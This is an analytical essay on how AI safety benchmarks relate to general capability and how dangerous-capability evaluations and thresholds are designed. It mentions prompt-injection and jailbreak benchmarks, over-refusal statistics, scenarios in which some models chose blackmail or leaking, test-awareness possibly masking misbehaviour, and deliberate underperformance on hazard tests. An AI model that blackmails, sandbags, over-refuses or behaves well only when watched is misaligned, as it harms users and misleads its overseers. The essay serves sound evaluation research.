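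In Ai2's results, most tests of refusing harmful requests correlate at about −0.9 with the safety axis, as if the safest models did worst on them. The minus sign has no meaning. The IRT formula uses only the product of a model's ability and an item's discrimination, so reversing the sign of both leaves every prediction unchanged. An ability of 2 with a discrimination of −0.5 gives −1, and so does an ability of −2 with a discrimination of 0.5. The program happened to settle on an axis that runs from safe to unsafe. The table reverses it, so that higher means safer:

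| Benchmark | General reasoning | Safety, sign reversed |
|---|---|---|
| JailbreakTrigger | 0.27 | 0.91 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.14 | 0.90 |
| HarmBench | 0.32 | 0.90 |
| Do-Anything-Now | 0.20 | 0.88 |
| WildGuardTest | 0.40 | 0.87 |
| StrongReject | −0.16 | 0.84 |
| XSTest | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| ToxiGen | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| BBQ | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| WMDP | −0.89 | −0.21 |

The signs within one column can be meaningfully compared. MMLU-Pro correlates at 0.97 with general reasoning and WMDP at −0.89, so models that do better on one tend to do worse on the other. This is because the safety suite gives credit for *not* supplying the hazardous answer. If it gave credit for correct answers, WMDP would look like another test of academic knowledge.

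BBQ's 0.85 fits Burnell and colleagues' earlier finding that BBQ shared a factor with GSM8K. Ai2 gives the example of a question about a grandson and grandfather trying to book an Uber, which tests for age bias but also requires a model to keep track of who is who. However, the 0.85 is for BBQ as a whole, and Ren and colleagues found that its ambiguous and disambiguated questions relate to capability in opposite ways. One of these sets may therefore measure bias despite the overall figure.

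Ai2 found that other benchmarks also mix prompts that measure different things. WildJailbreak has 2,250 prompts, including 250 harmless ones that test whether a model refuses too much. The harmful prompts align with the safety axis, while the harmless ones lean towards general reasoning. If every prompt counts equally, a model that refuses everything scores 89%. In HarmBench, plain requests for harm and requests with added context both align with safety, but requests to reproduce copyrighted text, such as song lyrics, align with it much less.

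Ai2's prediction test provides less evidence for the second dimension. BenchMIRT correctly predicted 79% of held-out answers, compared with 70% for a method that assumes a model does equally well on every question in a benchmark. Part of that nine-point gain may come from accounting for how hard each question is, which IRT with a single ability would also do.

All 100 models date from March 2025 or earlier, so the axes may not describe current models. The axes also depend on the choice of benchmarks, as Ai2 acknowledges. Six benchmarks test reasoning and at least six test whether a model resists harmful requests, so reasoning and refusal were the most likely dimensions to appear. Ai2 found the same two dimensions when it repeated the analysis from scratch, which shows that the calculation is stable but not that other benchmarks would give the same result.

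Desai and colleagues used a wider selection of benchmarks, 48 in their main analysis, and found that safety benchmarks often correlated more closely with capability benchmarks than with one another. For example, CALM, a test of bias, had a correlation of 0.57 with a reasoning test that involves matching descriptions of the same thing. They then tested whether individual answers were better predicted by one shared ability or by a separate ability for each benchmark. For CALM and the matching test, using separate abilities raised the AUC by 0.063, well above the average gain for a safety benchmark paired with a capability benchmark. So two benchmarks can rank models similarly even when their questions don't depend on the same ability.

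### Refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) looked for structure within safety alone in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, a study with the UK AI Security Institute. They used eight benchmarks, none of them a conventional capability test. They fitted a one-ability IRT model to each benchmark to estimate each language model's ability on it, then ran a factor analysis of the eight abilities across the 134 language models with complete data.

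One factor explained 47% of the variance and fitted badly, with an RMSEA of 0.32. Two explained 69%, with a comparative fit index of 0.88, and three explained 77%, with an index of 0.97. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues kept three:

- **Refusal strictness** covers HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB, which all reward refusing harmful requests. OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful, is at the opposite end.
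- **Truthfulness** covers TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer.
- **Contextual harm** covers AdvBench and Health-ORSC.

There is strong evidence for more than one factor, but not for a third. One form of parallel analysis kept three factors and another kept two. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues analysed the individual answers directly, BIC favoured two dimensions, but predictions for held-out models kept improving with a third and, slightly, with a fourth. The researchers say they can't cleanly decide between two and three.

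The third factor's name is doubtful too. AdvBench consists of harmful requests, and the study lists it as a test of refusal, like HarmBench. A program scores AdvBench and Health-ORSC by looking for set phrases, while a trained model of some kind scores the other six benchmarks, so the factor could partly reflect this difference in scoring. The factor also correlates at 0.65 with refusal strictness.

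The study's most useful result is that models which refuse more harmful requests usually refuse more harmless ones too. The first factor contrasts HarmBench and SORRY-Bench with OR-Bench-Hard. Abilities on the first two correlate at 0.89 with each other but at −0.67 to −0.77 with OR-Bench-Hard.

This trade-off isn't inevitable, because a model that got better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones would improve on both kinds of test. Suppose a model's HarmBench score is its discernment plus its strictness, its OR-Bench-Hard score is its discernment minus its strictness, and discernment and strictness are independent. A correlation between −0.67 and −0.77 then means that the variance of strictness is five to eight times that of discernment. On this simple account, these models differ much more in how readily they refuse than in how well they judge what to refuse.

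An average over refusal and over-refusal benchmarks depends on how many of each it includes. Suppose model A refuses 95% of harmful requests and answers 30% of harmless ones, while model B refuses 75% and answers 90%. With one benchmark of each kind, B averages 82.5 and A averages 62.5. The eight-benchmark suite has five tests of refusal and one of over-refusal. Over those six, A averages 84 and B averages 78.

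In BenchMIRT, scores on WildJailbreak's harmless prompts rose with general reasoning, whereas here scores on OR-Bench-Hard fall as refusal rises. These results can both be right, because OR-Bench-Hard's prompts look harmful, so a strict model will fail them, while easier harmless prompts may mostly test whether a model understands the request. The eight benchmarks here also include no reasoning tests, so the analysis had no general-reasoning axis to which OR-Bench-Hard could be linked.

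### Inside HarmBench

HarmBench appears in both studies as one of the clearest measures of refusal. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, asked whether it measures a single tendency to refuse harmful requests, using data from HELM Safety, a public leaderboard run by Stanford researchers. Four HELM Safety datasets could plausibly measure this tendency. The average pass rate was 67% on HarmBench but 92–94% on the other three, too high to separate most models. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) describes such ceiling effects as a general difficulty with safety benchmarks.

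The data cover 81 models and 398 items. HarmBench sorts the items in two ways. By type of request, 199 are direct, 99 put the request in a longer context, and 100 ask for copyrighted text. By topic, there are seven groups, such as cybercrime, misinformation and chemical or biological harm. Stewart and colleagues hid a fifth of the answers, fitted several IRT models to the rest, and compared the predictions by log-loss, where lower is better. The last column converts the log-loss into the typical probability that a model gave to the answer that actually occurred:

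| Structure | Log-loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| One ability, two-parameter | 0.470 | 63% |
| One ability, equal discrimination (Rasch) | 0.330 | 72% |
| One ability, three-parameter | 0.322 | 72% |
| Two to ten unnamed abilities | About 0.28 | 75% |
| Three abilities, one per type of request | 0.258 | 77% |
| Seven abilities, one per topic | 0.255 | 77% |

The first row makes the case against a single ability look stronger than it is. The Rasch model is a special case of the two-parameter model, so the two-parameter model should fit the training answers at least as well. It fitted them far worse, so the software failed to find a good solution. Jiang and colleagues warned that such problems can occur when a benchmark has many more questions than models. Stewart and colleagues therefore use the three-parameter version as their main comparison. A model with three abilities still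 did better than this version in all five random splits of the data.

Copyright accounts for much of the difference. The abilities for direct and contextual requests correlate at 0.79, but they correlate with the ability for copyright at only 0.45 and 0.60. Stewart and colleagues suggest that reproducing a text depends mostly on whether a model memorised it. A model that never memorised a song's lyrics can't recite them, so it can pass without refusing.

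With the copyright items removed, separate abilities for direct and contextual requests still predicted better than a single ability, with a log-loss of 0.278 against 0.293. This raised the typical probability by about one percentage point. The single-ability model in this comparison was again the two-parameter version, so some of the gain could come from poor estimation. Without the copyright items, HarmBench may measure one tendency closely enough for many purposes.

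Stewart and colleagues also used differential item functioning to compare OpenAI's 21 models with Anthropic's 11. Thirteen items still favoured one company's models after they matched models on the overall HarmBench score, but only one did when they matched separately within each type of request.

A score that combines different abilities can produce such differences by itself. Suppose a quarter of a benchmark's items test copyright. One company's model passes 95% of the copyright items and 75% of the rest, while another's passes 65% and 85%. Both score 80% overall, but the first will seem unexpectedly good at copyright items and bad at the others. Matching the models on copyright ability alone, instead of overall score, removes the discrepancy.

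However, the finer matching could hide real differences between the companies. It estimates ability from the same items it tests, so if one company trained its models particularly well on copyright requests, that would raise their estimated ability and the items may not be flagged. Two cybercrime items were still flagged after matching within topics. Comparing closed models with openly available ones produced no flags, although their average pass rates were 78% and 51%, because the method does not flag overall differences in ability.

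### Agents, metrics and a trade-off that vanished

A model that refuses to write a phishing email might still send one when it works as an agent. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) asked whether developers choosing a model could use one agent-safety benchmark in place of another. They ran four such benchmarks on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. In R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and labels each one safe or unsafe. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test whether an agent follows instructions that an attacker has hidden in its tools' output. AgentHarm tests whether an agent carries out harmful multi-step tasks. Only five models completed AgentDojo, so the comparisons use the other three benchmarks.

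Whether R-Judge seems to measure capability depends on how the evaluator adds up its answers. The table shows rank correlations across 20 models:

| R-Judge metric | With MMLU | With GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| F1, the official score | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Balanced accuracy, the average of the two rates below | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| Share of unsafe records that the model catches | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Share of safe records that the model clears | 0.16 | 0.07 |

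F1 combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are right. It gives no direct credit for correctly labeling a record safe. A model that always answers "unsafe" gets an F1 of 2π/(1 + π), where π is the fraction of records that are unsafe. In R-Judge, π is 0.527, so this strategy scores 0.69. Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower, although all five could tell safe from unsafe records to some degree.

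Across 18 models, Wang and colleagues found almost no correlation (+0.02) between how well a model cleared safe records on R-Judge and how well it did on AgentHarm. They had earlier thought there was a trade-off, because the correlation across seven models was −0.64. When they drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. The 18-model estimate is also uncertain, because leaving out a single developer moved it to anywhere between −0.22 and +0.39.

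The benchmarks still rank the same models very differently. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the weakest models in the study, had the best safety score on AgentHarm (0.89), but it correctly labeled only 4% of the safe records on R-Judge as safe. Its InjecAgent score depends on how invalid answers are counted, because only 116 of its 300 answers were valid. It resisted 32% of the attacks in those 116 cases. The figure falls to 12% if every invalid answer counts as a successful attack and rises to 74% if every one counts as safe.

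One notable agreement was between AgentHarm and a separate test of refusing harmful chat requests under jailbreaks. Their scores correlated at 0.72 after adjusting for MMLU and GPQA. The interval is wide (0.17 to 0.97), and it assumes that the two models without usable AgentHarm results wouldn't change the result. But because the tests differ in format, the correlation is some evidence that a tendency to go along with harmful requests carries over from chat to agent tasks.

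### Two axes, three factors or none

Parallel analysis retained no components in a principal component analysis of Wang and colleagues' data, whereas Ai2 found two dimensions and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found three factors. These results conflict less than they seem to.

The result of zero is mainly due to the small table, which had 18 models and five columns (R-Judge, InjecAgent, AgentHarm, MMLU and GPQA). With so few models, a correlation has to reach about 0.47 to be statistically significant, and the median correlation between the benchmarks was 0.22. Each kind of safety behaviour also had only one test, and, as in the four-benchmark example, an ability can't show up as a factor unless several tests measure it. Wang and colleagues therefore make no claim about hidden factors, and their data can't rule out the factors that others found.

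The two dimensions and the three factors may partly overlap. Refusal strictness covers much the same behaviour as Ai2's safety axis. The truthfulness factor could be largely general ability, because TruthfulQA scores followed capability closely in *Safetywashing*, and the factor's correlation with refusal strictness is only 0.01. But Ren and colleagues used a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, while Fonseca Rivera and colleagues scored written answers, so the *Safetywashing* result may not apply to this factor. Adding MMLU or a similar test to the eight benchmarks would help to settle this, because if it loaded on the truthfulness factor, the factor would be misnamed.

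Refusal of harmful requests is the strongest candidate for a separate dimension, because tests of it agree across different sets of models and its link with capability is weak and inconsistent in direction. More capable models did slightly worse against jailbreaks in *Safetywashing*, but HarmBench correlated at 0.32 with general reasoning in BenchMIRT, and Wang and colleagues' jailbreak test correlated with capability at 0.08 across 21 models and 0.34 across 41. "Refuses harmful requests" is therefore a reasonable label for a group of benchmarks, but "safety" is too broad because it also covers BBQ, WMDP and R-Judge, which have little in common with that group or with one another.

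### Ability and disposition

Many of these differences come from mixing what a model can do with what it tends to do. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) calls the first a capability and the second a propensity, or disposition. ETHICS tests the ability to recognise moral considerations, while MACHIAVELLI records a disposition, namely how a model behaves in a game. Ren and colleagues noticed that the ability tracked general capability and the dispositions didn't, but they warn against assuming the same of other tests.

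Abilities and dispositions also need different measurement models. In ordinary IRT, more ability always raises the chance of success. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) argues that too little or too much of a disposition can do harm. Each item therefore has a band of acceptable levels, and a model should succeed when its level is inside that band. For refusal, a harmful request sets a minimum strictness and a harmless one sets a maximum. If a model treats both requests as equally suspicious and the minimum is above the maximum, no level of strictness will pass both. To pass both, the model needs more ability to tell them apart.

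Low ability can also look like a good disposition. AgentHarm scores how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so an agent that tries and fails counts as safe. Suppose a weak model attempts 90% of harmful tasks and completes 20% of those attempts. It completes 18% of all the tasks, so its safety score is 0.82. A stronger model attempts only 25% but completes 80% of those attempts, or 20% of all the tasks, so its score is 0.80. The weak model looks slightly safer even though it attempts harmful tasks far more often. If it became as capable as the stronger model and still attempted 90% of the tasks, its score would fall to 0.28.

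This may help explain Llama 3.1 8B's high score. When Wang and colleagues used a second judge to measure how often models refused AgentHarm's tasks, the refusal rate correlated at only 0.69 with the official safety score. Evaluators could report refusal and success rates separately, because a single score can't show which of the two changed.

Models of similar ability can have very different dispositions. Wang and colleagues also put models in fictional scenarios where they could blackmail someone or leak information. Among three models with nearly equal capability scores, o3-mini avoided doing so in 99% of decisions, Grok 4.3 in 70% and DeepSeek-V3 in 19%. More capable models tended to behave worse, with a correlation of −0.44 across the first 21 models and −0.16 across 40, but both intervals include zero. Capability is therefore a weak predictor of how a model will behave in such a scenario.

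WMDP is almost entirely a test of ability. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) shows that four open models answered 78–86% of the biology questions and 65–77% of the chemistry questions correctly. One, gpt-oss-120b, refused 0.6% of the biology questions and 1.7% of the chemistry questions, and the others refused none. Some evaluators use a scoring method that doesn't allow refusals. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, the evaluators scored the chemistry questions by comparing the probabilities that the model assigned to each option.

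So the strong link between WMDP and general ability doesn't show whether more capable models are more willing to help with a weapon. It also doesn't show that a capable model must have this knowledge, since O'Brien and colleagues removed much of the biological knowledge and saw no loss of general ability. The Beam report adds that a high score doesn't show that a model would give dangerous help in a conversation or could use its knowledge in a multi-step task.

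## Designing dangerous-capability evaluations

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could enable severe harm, such as by helping someone make a weapon. Developers use the results to decide which safeguards a model needs before release, and sometimes before they finish training it. If scores on these tests closely follow general ability, a developer could skip many of the tests and monitor a general index such as Epoch AI's instead. But relying on the index could lead a developer to release a dangerous model unknowingly if the relationship is weak.

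### Hazards and thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last published in April 2025, tracks three hazards: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up its own improvement. OpenAI doesn't deploy a model that reaches the "High" threshold until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. For a model that reaches "Critical", it also requires safeguards during development. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was preparing a new version. But OpenAI still applied the framework in September, when its *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was its first model to reach Critical, for cybersecurity.

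The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July. The table paraphrases some of the two companies' thresholds:

| Hazard | What crosses the threshold | Company |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons | A model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage | Anthropic |
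| New chemical and biological weapons | A model can replace scarce, world-leading specialists, so that a well-funded team could develop such a weapon without them | Anthropic |
| Cybersecurity | A model finds unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develops ways to exploit them, with nobody guiding each step | OpenAI (Critical) |
| AI research | Models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or automation has plausibly doubled the rate of AI progress | Anthropic |
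| Loss of control | A model has enough autonomy, capacity for subterfuge and access to sensitive assets that it could plausibly carry out sabotage leading to a later catastrophe | Anthropic |

Regulators use similar categories. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act covers three risks: a model giving expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; a model committing cyberattacks or serious crimes without meaningful human oversight; and a model evading its developer's or user's control. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has four categories: the same weapons, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how the company meets both sets of rules, groups all of these as "systemic" risks.

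All these categories name outcomes, whereas a label such as "coding" is meant to name an ability. Breaking into a well-protected system takes programming, knowledge of common flaws, planning and persistence, so we have little reason to expect that it depends on a single "cyber" ability. Loss of control depends partly on factors other than ability, such as how much access a company gives its models.

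The thresholds are also described in words rather than as scores, so someone has to argue whether a model's scores meet them. Anthropic writes that it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations it will use to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. At OpenAI, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the top leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

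Some tests measure what a threshold describes more directly than others. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, describes simulations in which novices attempt the main steps of a biological attack, some with access to a model and some without. The difference between the two groups' success rates directly estimates how much the model helps. But such studies are expensive, so they tend to be small. If 2 of 20 novices succeed without the model and 6 of 20 succeed with it, the difference is 20 percentage points with a standard error of about 12, so the apparent tripling could easily be due to chance.

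A developer can decide that it has met a threshold without a test score that shows it. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a November 10 filing in which Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI research. The company based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, in the documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had judged that this model did not meet the threshold, but called the assessment uncertain.

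### How closely hazard scores follow general ability

The evidence is strongest for autonomy. METR's time horizons correlated at 0.92 with the capability scores behind Epoch AI's index. Most of METR's tasks involve software, though, and ordinary benchmarks cover software well. Time horizons might be less informative about how a model would perform on a long task in a laboratory.

Scores on tests of AI research don't rise so smoothly. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, compares three models on Anthropic's test of whether a model can substitute for the company's researchers. Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, the later Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, and an unreleased model called Model 2 scored 62.8%. The small drop between the two Mythos models may be noise, but a developer who assumed each new model would outscore the last would have ranked them in the wrong order.

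In biology, general ability is most strongly linked to knowledge, and models' knowledge of the hazardous facts in WMDP closely follows their general ability. In a compatible result, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *FUSE* that knowledge related to chemical and biological weapons rose within each of four families of commercial models, based on 12 models released over 41 months. Neither result covers the practical skill also needed to make a weapon.

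General training clearly matters for hacking ability. Kimi K3.1 Pro was much better at hacking than its predecessor, even though Moonshot AI had removed security data from the later training stages. However, CyberGym was one of the benchmarks at the far end of BenchPress's second component, so hacking scores probably also reflect something a general index doesn't measure.

Anthropic has released a few figures on model behaviour that are relevant to loss of control. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports them from a post by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan. In an automated audit where lower scores mean less misaligned behaviour, Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2 scored 2.67. The stronger models behaved better, but four models from one company are a small sample. Fable 5.2 also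 showed the most awareness that it might be in a test, which could explain its good behaviour.

The clearest exceptions to the trend come from deliberate changes to training data, as when O'Brien and colleagues removed text related to biological threats.

Few models have been tested on long, realistic hazard simulations, so we don't know how closely scores on them correlate with general ability. A correlation of 0.9 for a biology quiz doesn't justify assuming the same correlation for a simulated attack.

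### The chance of missing a threshold

The gap between a correlation of 0.9 and one of 0.7 matters a lot when a model is near a threshold. Suppose a developer hasn't run a hazard test on a new model, but predicts its score from its general ability. In standard deviations across models, the relation is

hazard score = r × general ability + error

where r is the correlation and the error has a standard deviation of √(1 − r²). With a correlation of 0.9, the typical error is √(1 − 0.81) = 0.44. If the predicted score is one standard deviation below the threshold, the model is really above it only if the error exceeds 1/0.44 = 2.3 times its typical size. For errors that follow a bell curve, the chance of that is about 1%. With a correlation of 0.7, the typical error is 0.71, the required error is only 1.4 times that size, and the chance is about 8%.

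| Correlation | Typical error | Chance of being above the threshold | Distance below at which the chance is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.07% | 0.73 |
| 0.9 | 0.44 | 1% | 1.01 |
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 5% | 1.40 |
| 0.7 | 0.71 | 8% | 1.66 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 12% | 2.01 |

These chances add up over many releases. If developers skip the test for ten such models and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one is above the threshold is about 10% with a correlation of 0.9 and 57% with a correlation of 0.7.

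The last column suggests how to use a general index to decide when to run the hazard test. A developer who will accept a 1% risk should run the test once the prediction comes within 1.01 standard deviations of the threshold if the correlation is 0.9. If the correlation is 0.7, the developer should test earlier, once the prediction comes within 1.66 standard deviations.

The correlation itself is uncertain. If the estimate of 0.9 comes from 20 models, its 95% interval is about 0.76 to 0.96, and the 1% chance could be anywhere from 0.02% to 6%.

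The correlation between hazard scores and general ability depends on which models are in the sample. Suppose hazard scores have a standard deviation of 20 points across all models and correlate with general ability at 0.9. Predicting hazard scores from general ability then has a typical error of 8.7 points. Among recent models that are half as spread out in general ability, the correlation falls to 0.72 and the standard deviation of hazard scores falls to 12.5 points, but the typical error is still 8.7 points. A score one standard deviation below the threshold is now 12.5 points below it instead of 20. Evaluators should therefore report prediction errors in points and avoid combining a correlation from one set of models with a standard deviation from another.

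These results don't cover models trained differently from those in the sample. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, or a model whose biology training data was filtered, the error could be many times the typical error.

### A general index as a trigger

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers use a single general measure for shared safety standards: pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts text after its initial training and before reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Pachocki as saying that OpenAI published its own figures even though they help competitors. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a plan in which developers would agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross each limit until their ability to understand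 and monitor AI had reached a milestone.

Pachocki had in mind using loss to limit development, but most of the reasons apply equally to using it to trigger hazard tests. According to 机器之心, the reasons are that loss covers a wide range of abilities in one number, doesn't saturate as benchmarks do, might signal abilities that nobody has tested yet, and is available before reinforcement learning begins.

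Training computation, which many laws use, is a worse trigger. California and New York set their thresholds for frontier models at 10²⁶ operations, but Anthropic says it trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer operations than that.

Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three problems with using it as a limit. The most basic is that it leaves out reinforcement learning. The table compares loss with AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which covers finished models. The figures are from 机器之心. The two companies' losses aren't comparable.

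| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

If OpenAI had started hazard tests whenever a model's loss fell below 0.88, it would have tested GPT-4.5 and skipped o3, which scored 12 points higher on the index. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning. An index based on finished models reflects that gain, but it is available too late to give warning before the reinforcement learning.

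Kaplan's second problem is that developers could easily make loss look worse without weakening the finished model, for example by changing how the last part of pretraining runs. To lower an AECI score, they would have to either sell a worse product or hide results, which auditors could more easily catch. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) make the same point in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* with a deliberately silly example: an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z would predict ordinary text badly. They still think limits on loss would be good, but not as good as other proposals.

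The third problem is that developers would shift effort from pretraining to reinforcement learning. Kaplan considers reinforcement learning riskier because a flaw in one of thousands of training environments can teach a model to chase scores. Kaplan cites the audit scores above as evidence that stronger pretraining doesn't make alignment worse, but accepts that they are preliminary. A loss threshold that triggers tests would create a weaker version of the same incentive, since a developer could avoid testing by keeping the loss just above it.

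The relationship between one general measure and another can also change over time. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025. According to 机器之心, the Epoch index did not speed up nearly as much. OpenAI measures its loss on text from its own codebase, so faster progress on code in particular could explain part of the difference. A trigger fitted to models from before 2026 would have needed refitting within months.

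Pachocki also acknowledged that loss isn't connected to evaluations that developers can act on, and this objection applies to every general index. A developer can't tell from a score of 180 whether to protect against hackers or against people making weapons. But a score used as a trigger only has to start the tests that will identify the threat. A false alarm from a trigger leads to one extra round of testing, whereas a false alarm from a limit on development could delay work by months. Evidence that is too weak to justify a limit can therefore be good enough for a trigger.

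A high index should start hazard tests, but a low one shouldn't cancel them if the developer has trained the model on relevant material. Kaplan's own proposal also combines methods, keeping loss as an early warning and adding an index of finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and measures of how far AI is speeding up AI research.

### When the hazard is general progress

Anthropic's threshold for AI research is unusual because it depends on general ability by definition. One way to meet it is for the rate of progress in "aggregate capabilities" to double, so that two years' progress happens in one, with automation as a plausible cause. If a normal year multiplied effective computing power by 9, a doubled year would multiply it by 81.

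A general index is then the natural measure. A comment on *Over eight months of progress in two*, a post about Mythos Preview, quotes a trend line that Anthropic fitted through its models up to Claude Opus 4.6. The line rises by about 13.6 AECI points a year. Opus 4.7 was 1.0 point above it, within the error bars. Doubling the trend's rate would mean about 27 points a year. Anthropic's unreleased models went from 175.8 in August 2026 to 186.3 in November, or roughly 42 points a year. But that rate is based on only three models over three months, and the policy doesn't specify an index or how points at different levels compare.

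Even a clear acceleration wouldn't reveal its cause. nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread that has continued since that year, points out that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did so in late 2025. The 2024 change is usually attributed to reinforcement learning for reasoning, and coding agents were then too weak to have helped much. Anthropic's acceleration could have the same cause, rather than being the result of AI automating research. To distinguish these explanations, a developer needs evidence about the research process itself, such as how long projects take with and without AI help.

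### Locating the threshold

A hazard test can still be worth running even if it measures only general ability. A correlation shows that hazard scores rise with general-ability scores, but not how high the hazard score is at a given level of general ability.

Suppose two hacking tests depend entirely on general ability and follow the item response curve, with a discrimination of 0.2 per index point and difficulties of 160 and 180. A model with an index of 170 would pass the easier test 88% of the time and the harder one 12% of the time. Both tests rank all models exactly as the index does, so they would look redundant in a factor analysis. But somebody had to run the tests on models near those levels to learn that a model at 170 usually passes one and fails the other, because nobody could have known this from the index alone.

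Difficulty is what matters for this purpose. A test that every model passes, or that every model fails, can't locate a threshold however valid its label is. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, show this with a simple mathematical model. They place dangers on a single scale of severity and take the highest level that a test detects as the estimate of how dangerous a model is. This is a lower bound, because a test can miss a danger but can't detect one that isn't there. The chance of noticing that a model has crossed a threshold is

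1 − exp(−s × d)

where d is how far the model is above the threshold and s is how sensitive the tests are over that stretch of the scale. With a sensitivity of 1, evaluators notice a model one unit above the threshold 63% of the time and a model two units above it 86% of the time. If no tests cover the first unit above the threshold, they never notice the model that is one unit above, and they notice the other only 63% of the time.

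Bova and colleagues recommend building tests both near the current frontier and well beyond it, so that a fast-improving model can't surpass all of them. Some of the harder tests will therefore go unused for a while. A test that no model can pass is also hard to validate, though human experts can show that the task is possible. The paper uses a single scale of severity, which is reasonable enough within one hazard but unrealistic across different hazards.

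Once a developer has located a threshold on the general index, it can run the hazard test less often, mainly on models near the threshold and models with unusual training.

### Tasks that need every step

Many harmful acts succeed only if every step does. Suppose a task has three steps, and a model succeeds at them 90%, 90% and 20% of the time. Its average of 67% makes it look fairly capable, but if the steps are independent, it completes all three only 16% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2). Another model that succeeds at each step 60% of the time has a lower average but completes the task 22% of the time.

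A model's chance of completing a dangerous task rises most when it improves on its weakest step, but a benchmark average counts that improvement the same as an equal gain on any other step. For example, a model might succeed 90% of the time on two steps of a task and 20% of the time on the third. If the steps are independent, raising the third to 60% triples the model's chance of completing the task, from 16% to 49%, while its average rises by only 13 points, to 80%.

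The assumption of independence is often wrong. With these three rates, the true chance of completing the task could be anywhere from 0% to 20%, depending on whether the model succeeds at the steps on the same occasions. Retries matter even more. If an attacker can see that the third step has failed and try it ten times, the chance of passing it at least once is 1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 89%, provided the attempts are independent. Hackers often find out immediately that an exploit hasn't worked, but someone making a biological weapon might not find out about a failed step until the end. An attacker who is already good at the third step doesn't need the model's help with it, which is one reason Anthropic's thresholds specify who the user is.

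A small improvement on each step of a long task can greatly raise the chance of completing it. The Last Ones, a cybersecurity test from the UK AI Security Institute, has 32 steps. *How good is Mythos?* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all of them in at least one of ten attempts. If the steps were independent and equally hard, a model with a 90% success rate per step would finish 3% of attempts, compared with 19% at a 95% rate and 72% at a 99% rate. A general index could rise steadily through this range while success on the whole attack went from rare to common.

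Evaluators should therefore test and report the steps separately, as well as the whole task. This takes more work, because experts have to divide the task and build a starting point for each step. Testing the steps separately also shows the model the plan. A model that can do each step when asked may not know which comes next, or may not notice an early mistake, so multiplying the step scores can overstate the danger. A few complete runs would show how large that error is. If a model completes far fewer tasks than its step scores predict, planning or recovering from mistakes is a step that the evaluators left out.

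### Matched harmless tasks

A low score on a dangerous-capability test is hard to interpret without a comparison. A model that solves 40% of a set of hacking tasks might be a poor programmer, or a good one that refuses, lacks knowledge of exploits, or is deliberately underperforming. Evaluators can narrow down the cause with harmless tasks that require the same skills, such as finding and repairing the kind of software flaw that the hacking tasks exploit, or planning an experiment with a harmless microbe instead of a dangerous one.

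If the model also scores about 40% on the harmless tasks, it probably lacks the general skill. If it scores 70%, it has the skill, and something specific to the hazard is lowering its score on the hazardous ones. The second case is more worrying because a user might overcome a refusal or supply the missing facts. For example, O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models answered biology questions well when the researchers gave them the relevant abstract.

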